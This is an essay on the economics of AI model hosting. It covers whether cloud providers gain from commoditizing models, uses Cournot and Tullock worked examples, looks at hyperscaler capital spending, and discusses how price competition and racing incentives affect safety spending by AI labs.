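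The Azure data are seriously limited, however, because OpenAI made the only widely used models on Azure during that period, so a company with two models may well have had two of OpenAI's. The records also end in June 2025, five months before Claude reached Foundry and ten months before OpenAI's models reached AWS. They can't show whether Jassy is right that most customers will come to use multiple models once several labs' models are in the same catalog.

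Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, a much higher rate than for people who joined later. The researchers argue that when a model is the first to do a difficult job well, customers build their software around it and have little reason to leave. The first people to try a new model may also be more committed users. But no group of Gemini 2.0 Flash users stayed in the same way, even though the model was cheap and very popular.

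The business that Amazon lost to Microsoft is further evidence that customers care which lab they buy from. Amazon was selling Claude for most of that time, so customers who saw Claude and GPT-4 as equivalent would have had little reason to go to Azure.

Switching models has become easier now that the catalogs overlap, and automatic routing may make it easier still. Nadella told Patel that one of his favorite settings in GitHub Copilot is "auto", which chooses the model. But labs are also working to make switching harder. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are building whole sets of products around their models. A company that adopts a lab's coding agent would have to replace more than a model name in its software to switch.

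Cost can still push a customer to leave a product it likes. In May 2026, Fortune reported that Microsoft was canceling licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because heavy use had made it too expensive, even though Microsoft's engineers had come to rely on it.

### Labs have kept a margin so far, but only by moving ahead

Even with loyal customers, labs would earn little if competition pushed their prices down to the cost of running the models. That doesn't seem to have happened to Anthropic in 2025. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who also took part in the Nadella interview, said Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from well below 40 percent to over 60 percent during the year. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, so at 60 percent a lab spends $40 to serve requests it charges $100 for.

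Patel gave no source for the figure, but Nadella didn't dispute it. The figure also fits how labs set prices. A lab that keeps a model at its launch price while making it cheaper to run will earn more on every request. In a commodity market, a rival would pass those savings on to customers and force the lab to do the same. By Patel's account, Anthropic's margin grew even though OpenAI, Google and xAI were competitive and there were more Chinese open models than ever.

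Gross margin leaves out what a lab spends on training, so a lab can make a profit on every request and still lose money on the model as a whole. Nadella's winner's curse could do the most damage here, because a lab has to earn back its training costs before competitors catch up. Du puts the training cost of GPT-4.5 at $340 million.

The early market for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, shows how briefly a lab can charge a high price for the same ability. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024. In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, at $0.55. Du takes this as proof that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost, though R1's more economical design may explain some of the gap. In the next quarter, OpenAI was again charging a high price, $10, for a better reasoning model, o3. A lab's margin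 therefore seems to depend on staying ahead, which means paying for one training run after another.

Du also measures the market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. Du reports that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. But Du had no sales data and estimated the shares from unspecified proxies. A fall in concentration is plausible, given how often the lead changed hands on OpenRouter, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

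Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" because its concentration score is below 2,500. But US regulators lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines, and the market would count as highly concentrated by that standard. Du estimates that the four largest labs together held 81 percent of it. Even a market with many sellers isn't necessarily a commodity market, because the sellers can offer different products, just as a city's restaurants can serve quite different food.

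### Which parts of the market behave like a commodity

Hosting open-weight models is the part of the AI model business closest to a commodity. Any company with enough chips can enter, prices change often, and the lab that released a model can't stop a new host from undercutting the others. Hosts still differ mainly in speed. About 14 percent of the time, a host ran a model more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model.

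Models for simple tasks also look like commodities on price. OpenRouter users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation in late 2025, against $1.40 for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). Translation users chose models with the lowest average test scores of any category, while programmers chose those with the highest. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that translation, trivia and legal queries may already be commoditized because a cheap model handles them well enough. Legal work is a doubtful case because developers using OpenRouter may ask easier questions than a law firm would.

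Low prices haven't always brought many suppliers, though. Translation was the most concentrated category that Demirer and colleagues measured, with a concentration index close to 8,000. Translation customers seem to have settled on one lab's cheap models, and a rival would have little room to undercut its prices.

Demirer and colleagues found that a closed model sold through several clouds usually costs almost the same from every host, which they attribute to contracts between labs and hosts. Claude, for example, is nearly the same product on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, yet the hosts barely compete on its list price. For a customer who has decided on Claude, the clouds are the interchangeable suppliers, so they have to compete on the terms and services around it.

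Frontier models are the least like commodities, especially for programming, where customers have paid more for better results and moved quickly to new releases. But the labs have become closer rivals. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top test score for about a year. Since the spring of 2024, the top model has changed more often, and the gains have usually been smaller. Most customers also don't use the best model. In December 2025, 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on the index, while the best model scored over 0.7.

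## Why would a cloud company want models to be cheap?

Customers who use an AI model in the cloud pay for both the model and the computers that run it. Economists call products that people use together complements. A fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, so when models get cheaper, customers use them more and need more computing. A cloud company can therefore gain from falling model prices, even though it sells models itself, as long as it can keep the prices of computing and the other services it sells with them from falling too.

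### How companies have used the strategy

The strategy's slogan comes from *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), an essay by Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." They make it easy for many firms to supply the complement, so competition pushes its price down toward cost.

Spolsky's best example is Microsoft, which licensed an operating system to IBM for its PC but was careful not to give IBM exclusive rights. Other manufacturers cloned the PC, and Microsoft sold the same system to hundreds of them. Competition cut most of the PC makers' profit, and their low prices brought in more buyers who needed Microsoft's software. Labs can also use this strategy against the clouds that host their models. OpenAI has been free to sell through any cloud since April 2026, which puts it in a position similar to Microsoft's,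 with the clouds as the PC makers.

Making one product cheap to sell more of another doesn't always work. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but the server business did badly. Sun Microsystems promoted free software and developed Java, which lets a program run on any company's machines. Spolsky asked what Sun would have left to charge for, since it was making both software and hardware cheap. Sun declined, and Oracle bought it in 2009.

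The writer Gwern Branwen has collected dozens of other cases in *Laws of Tech*, some from cloud computing and AI. For instance, Amazon's cloud offered Elasticsearch, a search program whose developer was moving away from open-source licensing. In 2019, Amazon, Netflix and Expedia announced their own free version. The neocloud CoreWeave was an early funder of EleutherAI, a group trying to make an open copy of GPT-3.

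Branwen cites Stability AI as a cautionary case. It paid to develop image models and released them for free, expecting to earn money from hosting and customizing them. Users took the models to cheaper hosts and specialized competitors instead. Free models help a company only if it also sells something that customers can't easily get elsewhere.

### A worked example

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the economics in 1838. Cournot (2008), a modern reprint of the chapter, uses the example of copper and zinc, each sold by a single company and bought only to make brass. Cournot showed that the two sellers split the profit equally and that buyers pay more for brass than they would if one company sold both metals. This is because each seller sets its price without considering that a high price also reduces the other's sales.

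In a hypothetical market, one lab sells a model for price *m* and one cloud sells the computing to run it for price *c*. Customers buy 100 − *m* − *c* units, and neither company has any costs. The cloud earns *c* × (100 − *m* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is half of 100 − *m*. The lab's best price is half of 100 − *c*. Both conditions hold only when each company charges 33.3. Customers then pay 66.7 per unit and buy 33.3 units, and each company earns 1,111.

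If many labs offer identical models and competition drives the price of a model to zero, the cloud's best price rises to 50. The combined price is still lower than before, so customers buy 50 units and the cloud earns 2,500. The cloud gains 1,389, of which 1,111 is profit the lab used to earn and only 278 is new. If identical clouds instead compete to serve a single lab, the lab earns the 2,500 and the clouds earn nothing.

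| Market | Model price | Cloud price | Total price | Cloud company earns | Lab's other owners earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, one cloud | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Many identical models, one cloud | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| One lab, many identical clouds | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| One lab, one cloud that owns 27 percent of it | 36.6 | 26.7 | 63.4 | 1,342 | 980 |
| One company that owns both | – | – | 50 | 2,500 | – |

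In the fourth row, the cloud owns a stake in the lab about the size of Microsoft's in OpenAI. The cloud now loses part of the lab's income whenever its own price drives a customer away, so it charges less. The lab takes advantage by charging more. The cloud earns 980 from computing and 362 from its stake, not counting what it paid for the shares.

This cloud would still earn more if models were free, 2,500 rather than 1,342. Its stake in the lab reduces the gain from free models from 1,389 to 1,158, and only full ownership would eliminate that gain. But a lab also has customers elsewhere, and the cloud shares in that profit too. If free models wiped out that profit as well, the cloud would be worse off if the lab had been earning more than about 4,290 outside this cloud, roughly three times what it earns within it. Microsoft could plausibly be in that position, since OpenAI has a large business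 of its own, including ChatGPT.

A company that owns both layers, as Google does with Gemini and Google Cloud, sets one price for the pair. It charges 50 and earns 2,500 without needing anyone else's model to be free. But it has to pay for training, which a cloud relying on free outside models avoids. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that an integrated company saves the license fee between its two halves, but if it uses only its own model, it can't switch to one that is cheaper to adapt. Google limits this problem by also selling Claude and other labs' models.

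Cournot extended the result to more than two products, and the total price rises with each extra monopolist. If a monopoly chip maker joined the example, all three companies would charge 25, customers would pay 75, and the cloud would earn only 625. This helps explain why hyperscalers design their own chips.

The example treats rival models as identical, which frontier models are not. *Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) studied a monopolist whose complement comes in a better and a worse version, based on the case of Microsoft's Windows and processors from Intel and AMD. It found that competition between the processor makers helped Microsoft when their chips were close in quality, but that AMD's presence could make Microsoft worse off when the quality gap was large. Microsoft expected to sell upgrades and applications to each new PC owner later, so it was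 willing to price Windows very low, and Intel could respond by charging more.

A cloud company also expects to sell other services later, such as storage and databases. By analogy, it would benefit most from cheap models that are nearly as good as the best ones. A cheap model far behind Claude or GPT-6 might do little to lower what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge.

### What the hosts are doing

Hosts have made open-weight models easy to buy, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that running open weights well takes AI chips, specialist staff, and systems for testing and monitoring. Only a small part of the market can therefore do it alone. Everyone else needs a host, which can sell them computing without sharing the revenue with a powerful lab.

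Amazon (2026) went further on December 1 by releasing Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house. Ergo is designed for software engineering and for agents, and Amazon promotes it as one of the fastest and cheapest models available. Amazon's results show how close it comes to the closed models on some tasks and how far behind it is on others:

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
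|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (agent tasks) | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Amazon's own business tasks, kept out of training | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Amazon considers its own tasks the most objective measure, and the closed models do much better on them. If Amazon is right, Ergo puts more pressure on prices for routine coding and agent work than for the hardest jobs.

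Customers can download Ergo for free, but Amazon's cloud has an advantage in running it. *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026), which carries a TechCrunch report, says that Amazon has optimized the model for its own chips and that it's unclear how easy it will be at first to run Ergo elsewhere. On Bedrock, Ergo produces over 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a limited preview that adds a new chip, Trainium3SR, reaches 2,200. Amazon plans to tune its partners' models for the new chip too. Giving away a model that runs best on Amazon's own machines is close to a textbook case of Spolsky's strategy.

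Routing tools are another sign that cloud companies want models to be cheap. AWS introduced a routing feature for Bedrock on the day it released Ergo. The feature estimates the difficulty of each request and picks a suitable model. Customers can first run it in "shadow mode", which compares its choices with their live traffic. EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026) reports that it could save customers up to 50 percent.

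A Taiwanese news report, *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本* (何, 2026), says the saving is measured against always using the strongest model in the same family. A customer could therefore get the saving by moving simple requests from a large Claude model to a small one. Anthropic would earn less but keep the customer. Routing requests between different labs' models would do more to make the labs interchangeable.

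Routing also addresses a difficulty that Spolsky saw in 2002. He thought software could easily commoditize hardware, because a thin layer of code can hide the differences between machines. He thought it was incredibly hard for hardware to commoditize software, because people get used to a particular program and even small differences make switching a nuisance. Cloud companies hoping to commoditize models would face the same difficulty, but a router can hide some of the differences between models, much as a thin layer of code does for machines.

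*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a lab that sells its model to app developers while competing with them through its own app. Such a lab has an incentive to give the developers worse service, but the incentive weakens when routing and model-neutral tools let developers switch models easily. Being able to switch could also protect hosts that build their own products on labs' models, as Microsoft does with Copilot.

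These tools can also hurt the host. AWS launched smart routing together with Bedrock Gateway, which lets administrators control spending on models hosted by AWS, by other providers or on a company's own machines. A customer who manages all three from one place may find it easier to leave AWS. Amazon seems to be betting, somewhat as Sun did, that owning the tool customers use to manage their models is worth that risk.

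Microsoft relies more on tuning. It launched seven in-house MAI models in June 2026 and now uses them in its own products wherever they match or beat a frontier model, according to State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026). Microsoft reports that an MAI model cut costs in PowerPoint by 84 percent compared with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. It also reports that a tuned MAI model beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost in work with the consultancy McKinsey.

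Microsoft sells customers the same approach through Frontier Tuning, a service that trains models on a company's own tasks. It is one of the tools for the "learning loop" that Nadella recommends. But State of AI objects that the tests, memory and training tools in that loop would all be on Microsoft's platform. The customer would depend less on a lab and more on Microsoft, which the theory predicts a host would want.

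### Other explanations for the same conduct

Hosts might do all of this without planning to weaken the labs. Customers have been asking for cheaper AI. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AWS presented its routing and budget tools as a response to rising inference costs. 何 cites a survey by the data company Cloudera in which 89 percent of companies had cut back or redesigned AI projects because of cost. A host that ignored this demand would risk losing business, whatever it thought about the labs.

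Customer demand may also explain much of why Amazon released Ergo. Amazon says customers want open weights so that they can control their AI and adapt it with their own data. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) observes that Ergo costs more to run on a company's own machines and that businesses accept this to keep their data in-house. Those buyers want control more than a low price. Amazon could have served many of them with Chinese open models it already hosted, though some customers may refuse to use those. Its decision to train its own model with 1.1 trillion parameters suggests it wanted to do more than fill a gap in its catalog.

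Hedging fits the evidence well. The day after releasing Ergo, Amazon expanded its sales of Claude. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announces that customers can now run Claude in their own data centers on AWS equipment. The same week, AWS added OpenAI's security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to Bedrock, according to Haranas's *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). It makes sense for a company to back every outcome if it doesn't know which lab will lead or whether models will become commodities. But Branwen's theory predicts much the same conduct, since he compares the ideal commoditizer to an arms dealer who sells to all sides. Selling costly models alongside cheap ones therefore can't settle which motive is stronger.

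Scarce capacity is a more serious challenge to the theory. The cloud in the worked example gains partly because cheap models bring in more customers, but a cloud with no spare chips can't serve them. Cournot also considered this case. Suppose the cloud in the example can supply only 20 units. Customers will pay a combined 80 for each unit, but Cournot's equations no longer determine how the two sellers divide that amount. Each seller could get anywhere from 20 to 60 per unit, so the cloud could earn between 400 and 1,200. At the top of that range, it would earn more with an expensive model than the 1,111 it earned when it had spare chips. Free models would still give it 1,600, but the entire gain would come at the lab's expense.

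Demand has grown fast. Weekly usage on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and attributes the surge to agents, which use many more tokens per task than a simple chatbot. Falling prices probably helped too, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. While capacity is short, a host has good reason to sell it to whoever pays most, and that may be a customer of an expensive frontier model.

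Labs are also among the clouds' largest customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a cycle in which a hyperscaler invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on the hyperscaler's computers. The hyperscaler gains from the sales and from any rise in the value of its shares in the lab. In the worked example, a lab that spent its entire profit on computing would raise the cloud's income to at most 2,222, which is less than free models would bring. But real labs also spend billions from outside investors. Driving the labs' profits to zero could scare those investors away and cost the clouds more than they gained.

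The motive therefore seems strongest for routine work, where open models are already close substitutes, and weaker for the most capable models. Amazon and Microsoft currently have more to gain from selling those models and holding shares in the labs that make them than from making the models worthless.

### What cheap models mean for safety

A host that pushes down the price of models also spreads what they can do. Ergo scored higher on Amazon's own tasks than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models. Unlike those models, Ergo is free for anyone to download, which helps small companies and safety researchers, but also people who want to misuse it. (What hosts test before they list an open model is a separate matter.)

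Cheap models also leave labs with less money for safety. In *Laws of Tech*, Branwen asks more generally how companies with almost no profit can afford to develop the new technology that the dominant company wants from them. He notes that Apple apparently has to lend money to its hardware suppliers for this reason. A lab with so little profit might depend on a cloud company to pay for its safety research, or do less of it. Anthropic's reported margins suggest that the leading labs aren't in that position yet.

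The worked example shows how competition affects a safeguard that costs money on every request, such as a safety classifier that costs 3 per unit. With one lab and one cloud, the classifier reduces each company's profit from 1,111 to 1,045. When competition among many identical models has made them cheap, a lab that adds the classifier alone must either absorb the cost or charge 3 more than its rivals and lose its customers. If the cloud required every lab to use one, the labs could all raise their prices together, but the cloud's own profit would fall from 2,500 to 2,352.

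A cloud company might take responsibility for the safety of the models it hosts to protect its reputation. Banks and hospitals trust hyperscalers with their most sensitive records, and a scandal over one cheap model could cost a host far more than it earned from that model. Hosts can also sell safety as a product. Kelly (2026) reports in *Trust and security top of mind* that governance and security were central to the agent strategy AWS chief executive Matt Garman presented in December. One of the new products, Greenlight, turns a customer's written rules into limits that AWS says agents can't work around.

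Those incentives are strongest for harms that customers notice, such as a data leak or an agent that deletes files. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as someone using a model to attack another company's network. A host that wants to protect its reputation also can't control copies that run elsewhere, even though Amazon's name stays on every downloaded copy of Ergo.

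## If models are a commodity, what are the clouds racing for?

If models are a commodity and several companies will end up with equally good ones, none of them gains much by finishing first, so none has a strong reason to skip safety precautions. But big cloud companies roughly doubled their capital spending in 2026, and three of the four hosts still train large models of their own.

### Why a decisive prize makes teams take risks

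*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI, which the paper assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster and everyone's payoff is 0.

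A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. Enmity in this sense doesn't require ill will. A company has high enmity if it expects the winner to take the whole market, and low enmity if it expects to keep a good share whoever wins.

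Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, where *s* is the safety level. With *n* teams, each team would have won without the cut one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* equals µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety.

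The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies them with µ = 2, so capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, no capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

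Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

The result on information surprised the authors. Ignorance is the safest condition, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. (Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, if both enmity and µ are low.)

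Halving enmity in the four-team race makes it much safer in every column, which supports the hopeful view. But the model leaves out a lot. It covers only a single race and has no customers who might refuse to buy an unsafe product. Its teams can compete only by giving up safety, whereas cloud companies compete mostly by spending money.

### A shared market can cost as much to fight over

Economists often study competitive spending with a model called a Tullock contest. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the cloud market. Four firms compete for a market worth 1,000. Each firm's share is its own spending raised to the power *r*, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four. The exponent *r* measures how decisive a lead in spending is. At *r* = 1, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets twice the rival's share, and at higher values it gets more than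 twice.

If *V* is the value of the market and *n* the number of firms, each firm's best choice is to spend *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

| *r* | Each firm spends | All four spend | Each firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94 | 375 | 156 |
| 1 | 188 | 750 | 63 |
| 4/3 | 250 | 1,000 | 0 |

At *r* = 1, a firm that halved its spending alone would save 94 but lose 107, because its market share would fall from 25 to about 14 percent. If all four halved their spending together, each would keep its quarter of the market and be left with 156. But any one of them could then go back to spending 188, take 40 percent of the market and be left with about 213. So the firms would all like to spend less, but none can do it alone without losing money.

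The formula doesn't depend on how the prize is awarded. The 25 percent can be a quarter of the customers or a one-in-four chance of winning everything. A firm that cares only about its average profit will spend 188 either way, so the spending race may continue even if firms stop believing in a decisive prize.

Commoditization would reduce spending if it also made a lead less decisive. Lowering *r* from 1 to 0.5 halves what each firm spends. But cheap models may enlarge the market for computing, and if the market doubled to 2,000 while *r* fell to 0.5, each firm would again spend 188. Doubling the number of firms from four to eight reduces what each one spends but raises the total at *r* = 1 from 750 to 875.

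In the lottery, three of the four firms lose everything they spent, while in the shared market all four end up 63 ahead. Executives who fear bankruptcy or their own dismissal care about that difference even if the average payoff is the same in both cases.

Sharing the market may also change how much a firm loses by waiting for a safety check. Suppose the 1,000 is a year's sales, and a check delays one firm's launch by a month. If the market stays shared, the firm loses at most about a month of its 250, or 21, provided customers come back. If the first firm to launch takes the whole market, the same delay could cost it all 1,000.

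Developers on OpenRouter tended to stay with the first model that did a difficult job well, so a month's delay could cost a lab much more than a month's sales. A host is in a better position than the lab because it can sell another lab's model in the meantime. That should make hosts more patient about safety checks, at least for models they didn't build themselves.

### How much the clouds are spending

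Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the research firm TrendForce's estimates of capital spending, meaning what companies pay for buildings and equipment. The estimates cover nine cloud and internet companies (the four hosts, Meta and four Chinese firms). TrendForce expects their combined spending to rise 106 percent to $957 billion in 2026, which implies about $465 billion in 2025, and to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027.

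Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon accounts for about $220 billion of that, and Millward reports that it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and over $300 billion in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026).

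Companies have also signed contracts for later years. By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed about $1.3 trillion to future leases and $1.9 trillion to other purchases, according to Bloomberg's count, reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier.

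The $3 trillion is a rough total. It mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, and each company reports its commitments differently. It also includes some spending unrelated to data centers, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for content. But it leaves out leases already in force, as 凤凰网's *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单* (2026) notes.

Even very profitable companies are spending more cash than their operations bring in. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its free cash flow, the cash left from its business after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion. The two figures can differ this much because accountants spread the cost of a data center over many years, while the company has to pay builders and chip makers now. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's capital spending at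 121 percent of the cash from its operations. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, during the quarter.

Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before Alphabet's did. Oracle expects it to be positive again in 2028, partly by having suppliers finance equipment and customers pay in advance. The rating agency S&P Global expects negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for a group of six companies that includes all four hosts, with a recovery by 2029 (界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026)).

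Heavy spending doesn't prove that the clouds are racing, however. In a Tullock contest, spending only moves customers from one firm to another, but data centers produce something that customers buy. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to about $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026). Amazon's Jassy told investors that "almost as fast as we install capacity, customers are gobbling it up". With demand this high, a company with no rivals might also build quickly, though it would probably worry less about being late.

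### What is scarce

Fear of being late makes more sense if latecomers can't get what they need. A large data center needs a site with an electricity supply, and the biggest ones now use around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon has planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters and already sees gigawatt-size deals running into 2029. Meta, which isn't one of the four hosts but competes with them for sites, has committed more than $800 billion, a bit under half of it for data center leases that haven't started.

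A cloud company that runs short of capacity can rent from a neocloud, but Jassy says the operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower than with long-term data center leases. He was defending his own strategy, since Amazon owns most of its capacity or leases it long term. If he is even roughly right, a cloud company has good reason to commit to sites years before it knows whose models will run there.

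AI chips are the next bottleneck. AWS installs about one every 14 seconds. Millward also reports that memory is expensive throughout the industry. When cloud companies all bid for the same parts, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices, so doubling capital spending doesn't double computing power.

Designing their own chips gives the clouds some protection. Silicon Canals reports that Microsoft's Maia 200 chip runs both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own, and that Microsoft says the chip delivers 30 percent more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centers. A chip that can serve any lab's model fits well with the view that models are a commodity.

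The clouds are also competing for long customer contracts. Jassy estimates that about 85 percent of the world's IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises, and that moving those systems to the cloud will take 10 to 20 years. He argues that once customers have their data on AWS, they run inference near it and buy more storage and networking too. A bank that signs with AWS to get Claude could still be paying for storage long after it has replaced Claude with another model.

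On Microsoft's July 29 earnings call, Nadella again advised companies to make their models replaceable, this time by keeping them separate from the "harness", the software that holds an AI system's memory, context and permitted actions. Microsoft sells such software. It reported that the number of customers building with several providers' models had grown fivefold since the start of 2026.

Scarcity probably raises *r* in the contest. Only one company can lease a given site, so getting there first matters more when sites are scarce. But the clouds risk all building until the scarcity ends. They would then be selling a commodity themselves, with decades of lease payments still to make. Stanciuc notes that the research firm Gartner has already warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

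### Have the hosts left the frontier race?

Oracle has no frontier model, yet it spent so much on data centers that its free cash flow turned negative before Alphabet's did. This is the clearest sign that a cloud company can join the spending race without competing to build the best model.

Google competes on both models and compute. On October 28 it released a new version of Gemini, called Carbon, which chief executive Sundar Pichai said was better than the previous version, Argon, in almost every area. The Gemini app has reached a billion users.

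Amazon's position is harder to interpret. Peter DeSantis, who leads a unit named after artificial general intelligence, presented the company's open-weight model, Ergo, at its cloud conference, re:Invent, in December 2026. Amazon says customers had asked for an open-weight model from a US provider in particular (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri as saying that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

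Amazon's own results support Gualtieri, especially on its test of very long tasks. Ergo scored 20.5, ahead of every other open-weight model Amazon tried, but GPT-6 Astra scored 44.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 72.6. Ergo compares better on price. On Amazon's software engineering tasks, it took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, about 10 percent less than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open model. Amazon is still training large models, but for now it seems to be competing to offer the best cheap model rather than the most capable one.

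Microsoft says it wants to be at the frontier. When it launched seven MAI models in June, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) that the company was "building a superintelligence lab". He expected the computing power used to train frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years. In *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI calls the company's goal "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI designed to serve people. In August, Ali Farhadi, the head of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency (Foley, *Microsoft 2.5*, 2026).

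Microsoft has put resources behind these statements. Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* reports that Microsoft trained the June models from scratch, without distillation, the cheaper method of training a model to imitate a stronger one. According to the reference page *mai 1*, Microsoft used 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips to train the model underlying its first reasoning model, and this underlying model, MAI-Base-1, has about a trillion parameters. Its successor, MAI-Base-2, announced in October, has 2.8 trillion.

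Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, says Microsoft ran the comparison privately. A base model comes out of the first stage of training, so beating OpenAI's doesn't guarantee a better product. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra by then.

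Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) gives its mission as building "the very best models in the world", but Microsoft's own models look more like cheap substitutes for frontier models. The same announcement, which covers seven more models released in November, promotes MAI Code 2 for reaching 96 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at 5 percent of the price. If buyers come to see these two models as equivalent, Microsoft will have helped make Nadella's commodity claim true.

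A company that expects models to be interchangeable may be aiming for superintelligence as insurance. Nadella has conceded that if one model were far better than the rest, its maker would take the whole market. A company that thinks this unlikely may still pay for its own lab, because the loss would be so large if it happened.

Suleyman's comparison also gave Microsoft detailed knowledge of a rival's capability, which Armstrong and his coauthors found can make a race more dangerous. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has the opposite effect, lowering its enmity because it would share in OpenAI's success. It would not share in Google's success in the same way if Google won.

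## Does the data center buildout speed up frontier AI?

Oracle owns the AI chips for a data center under construction in New Mexico, and OpenAI will use them. In *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, the research group Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the site will have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. Epoch AI estimates that all of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025.

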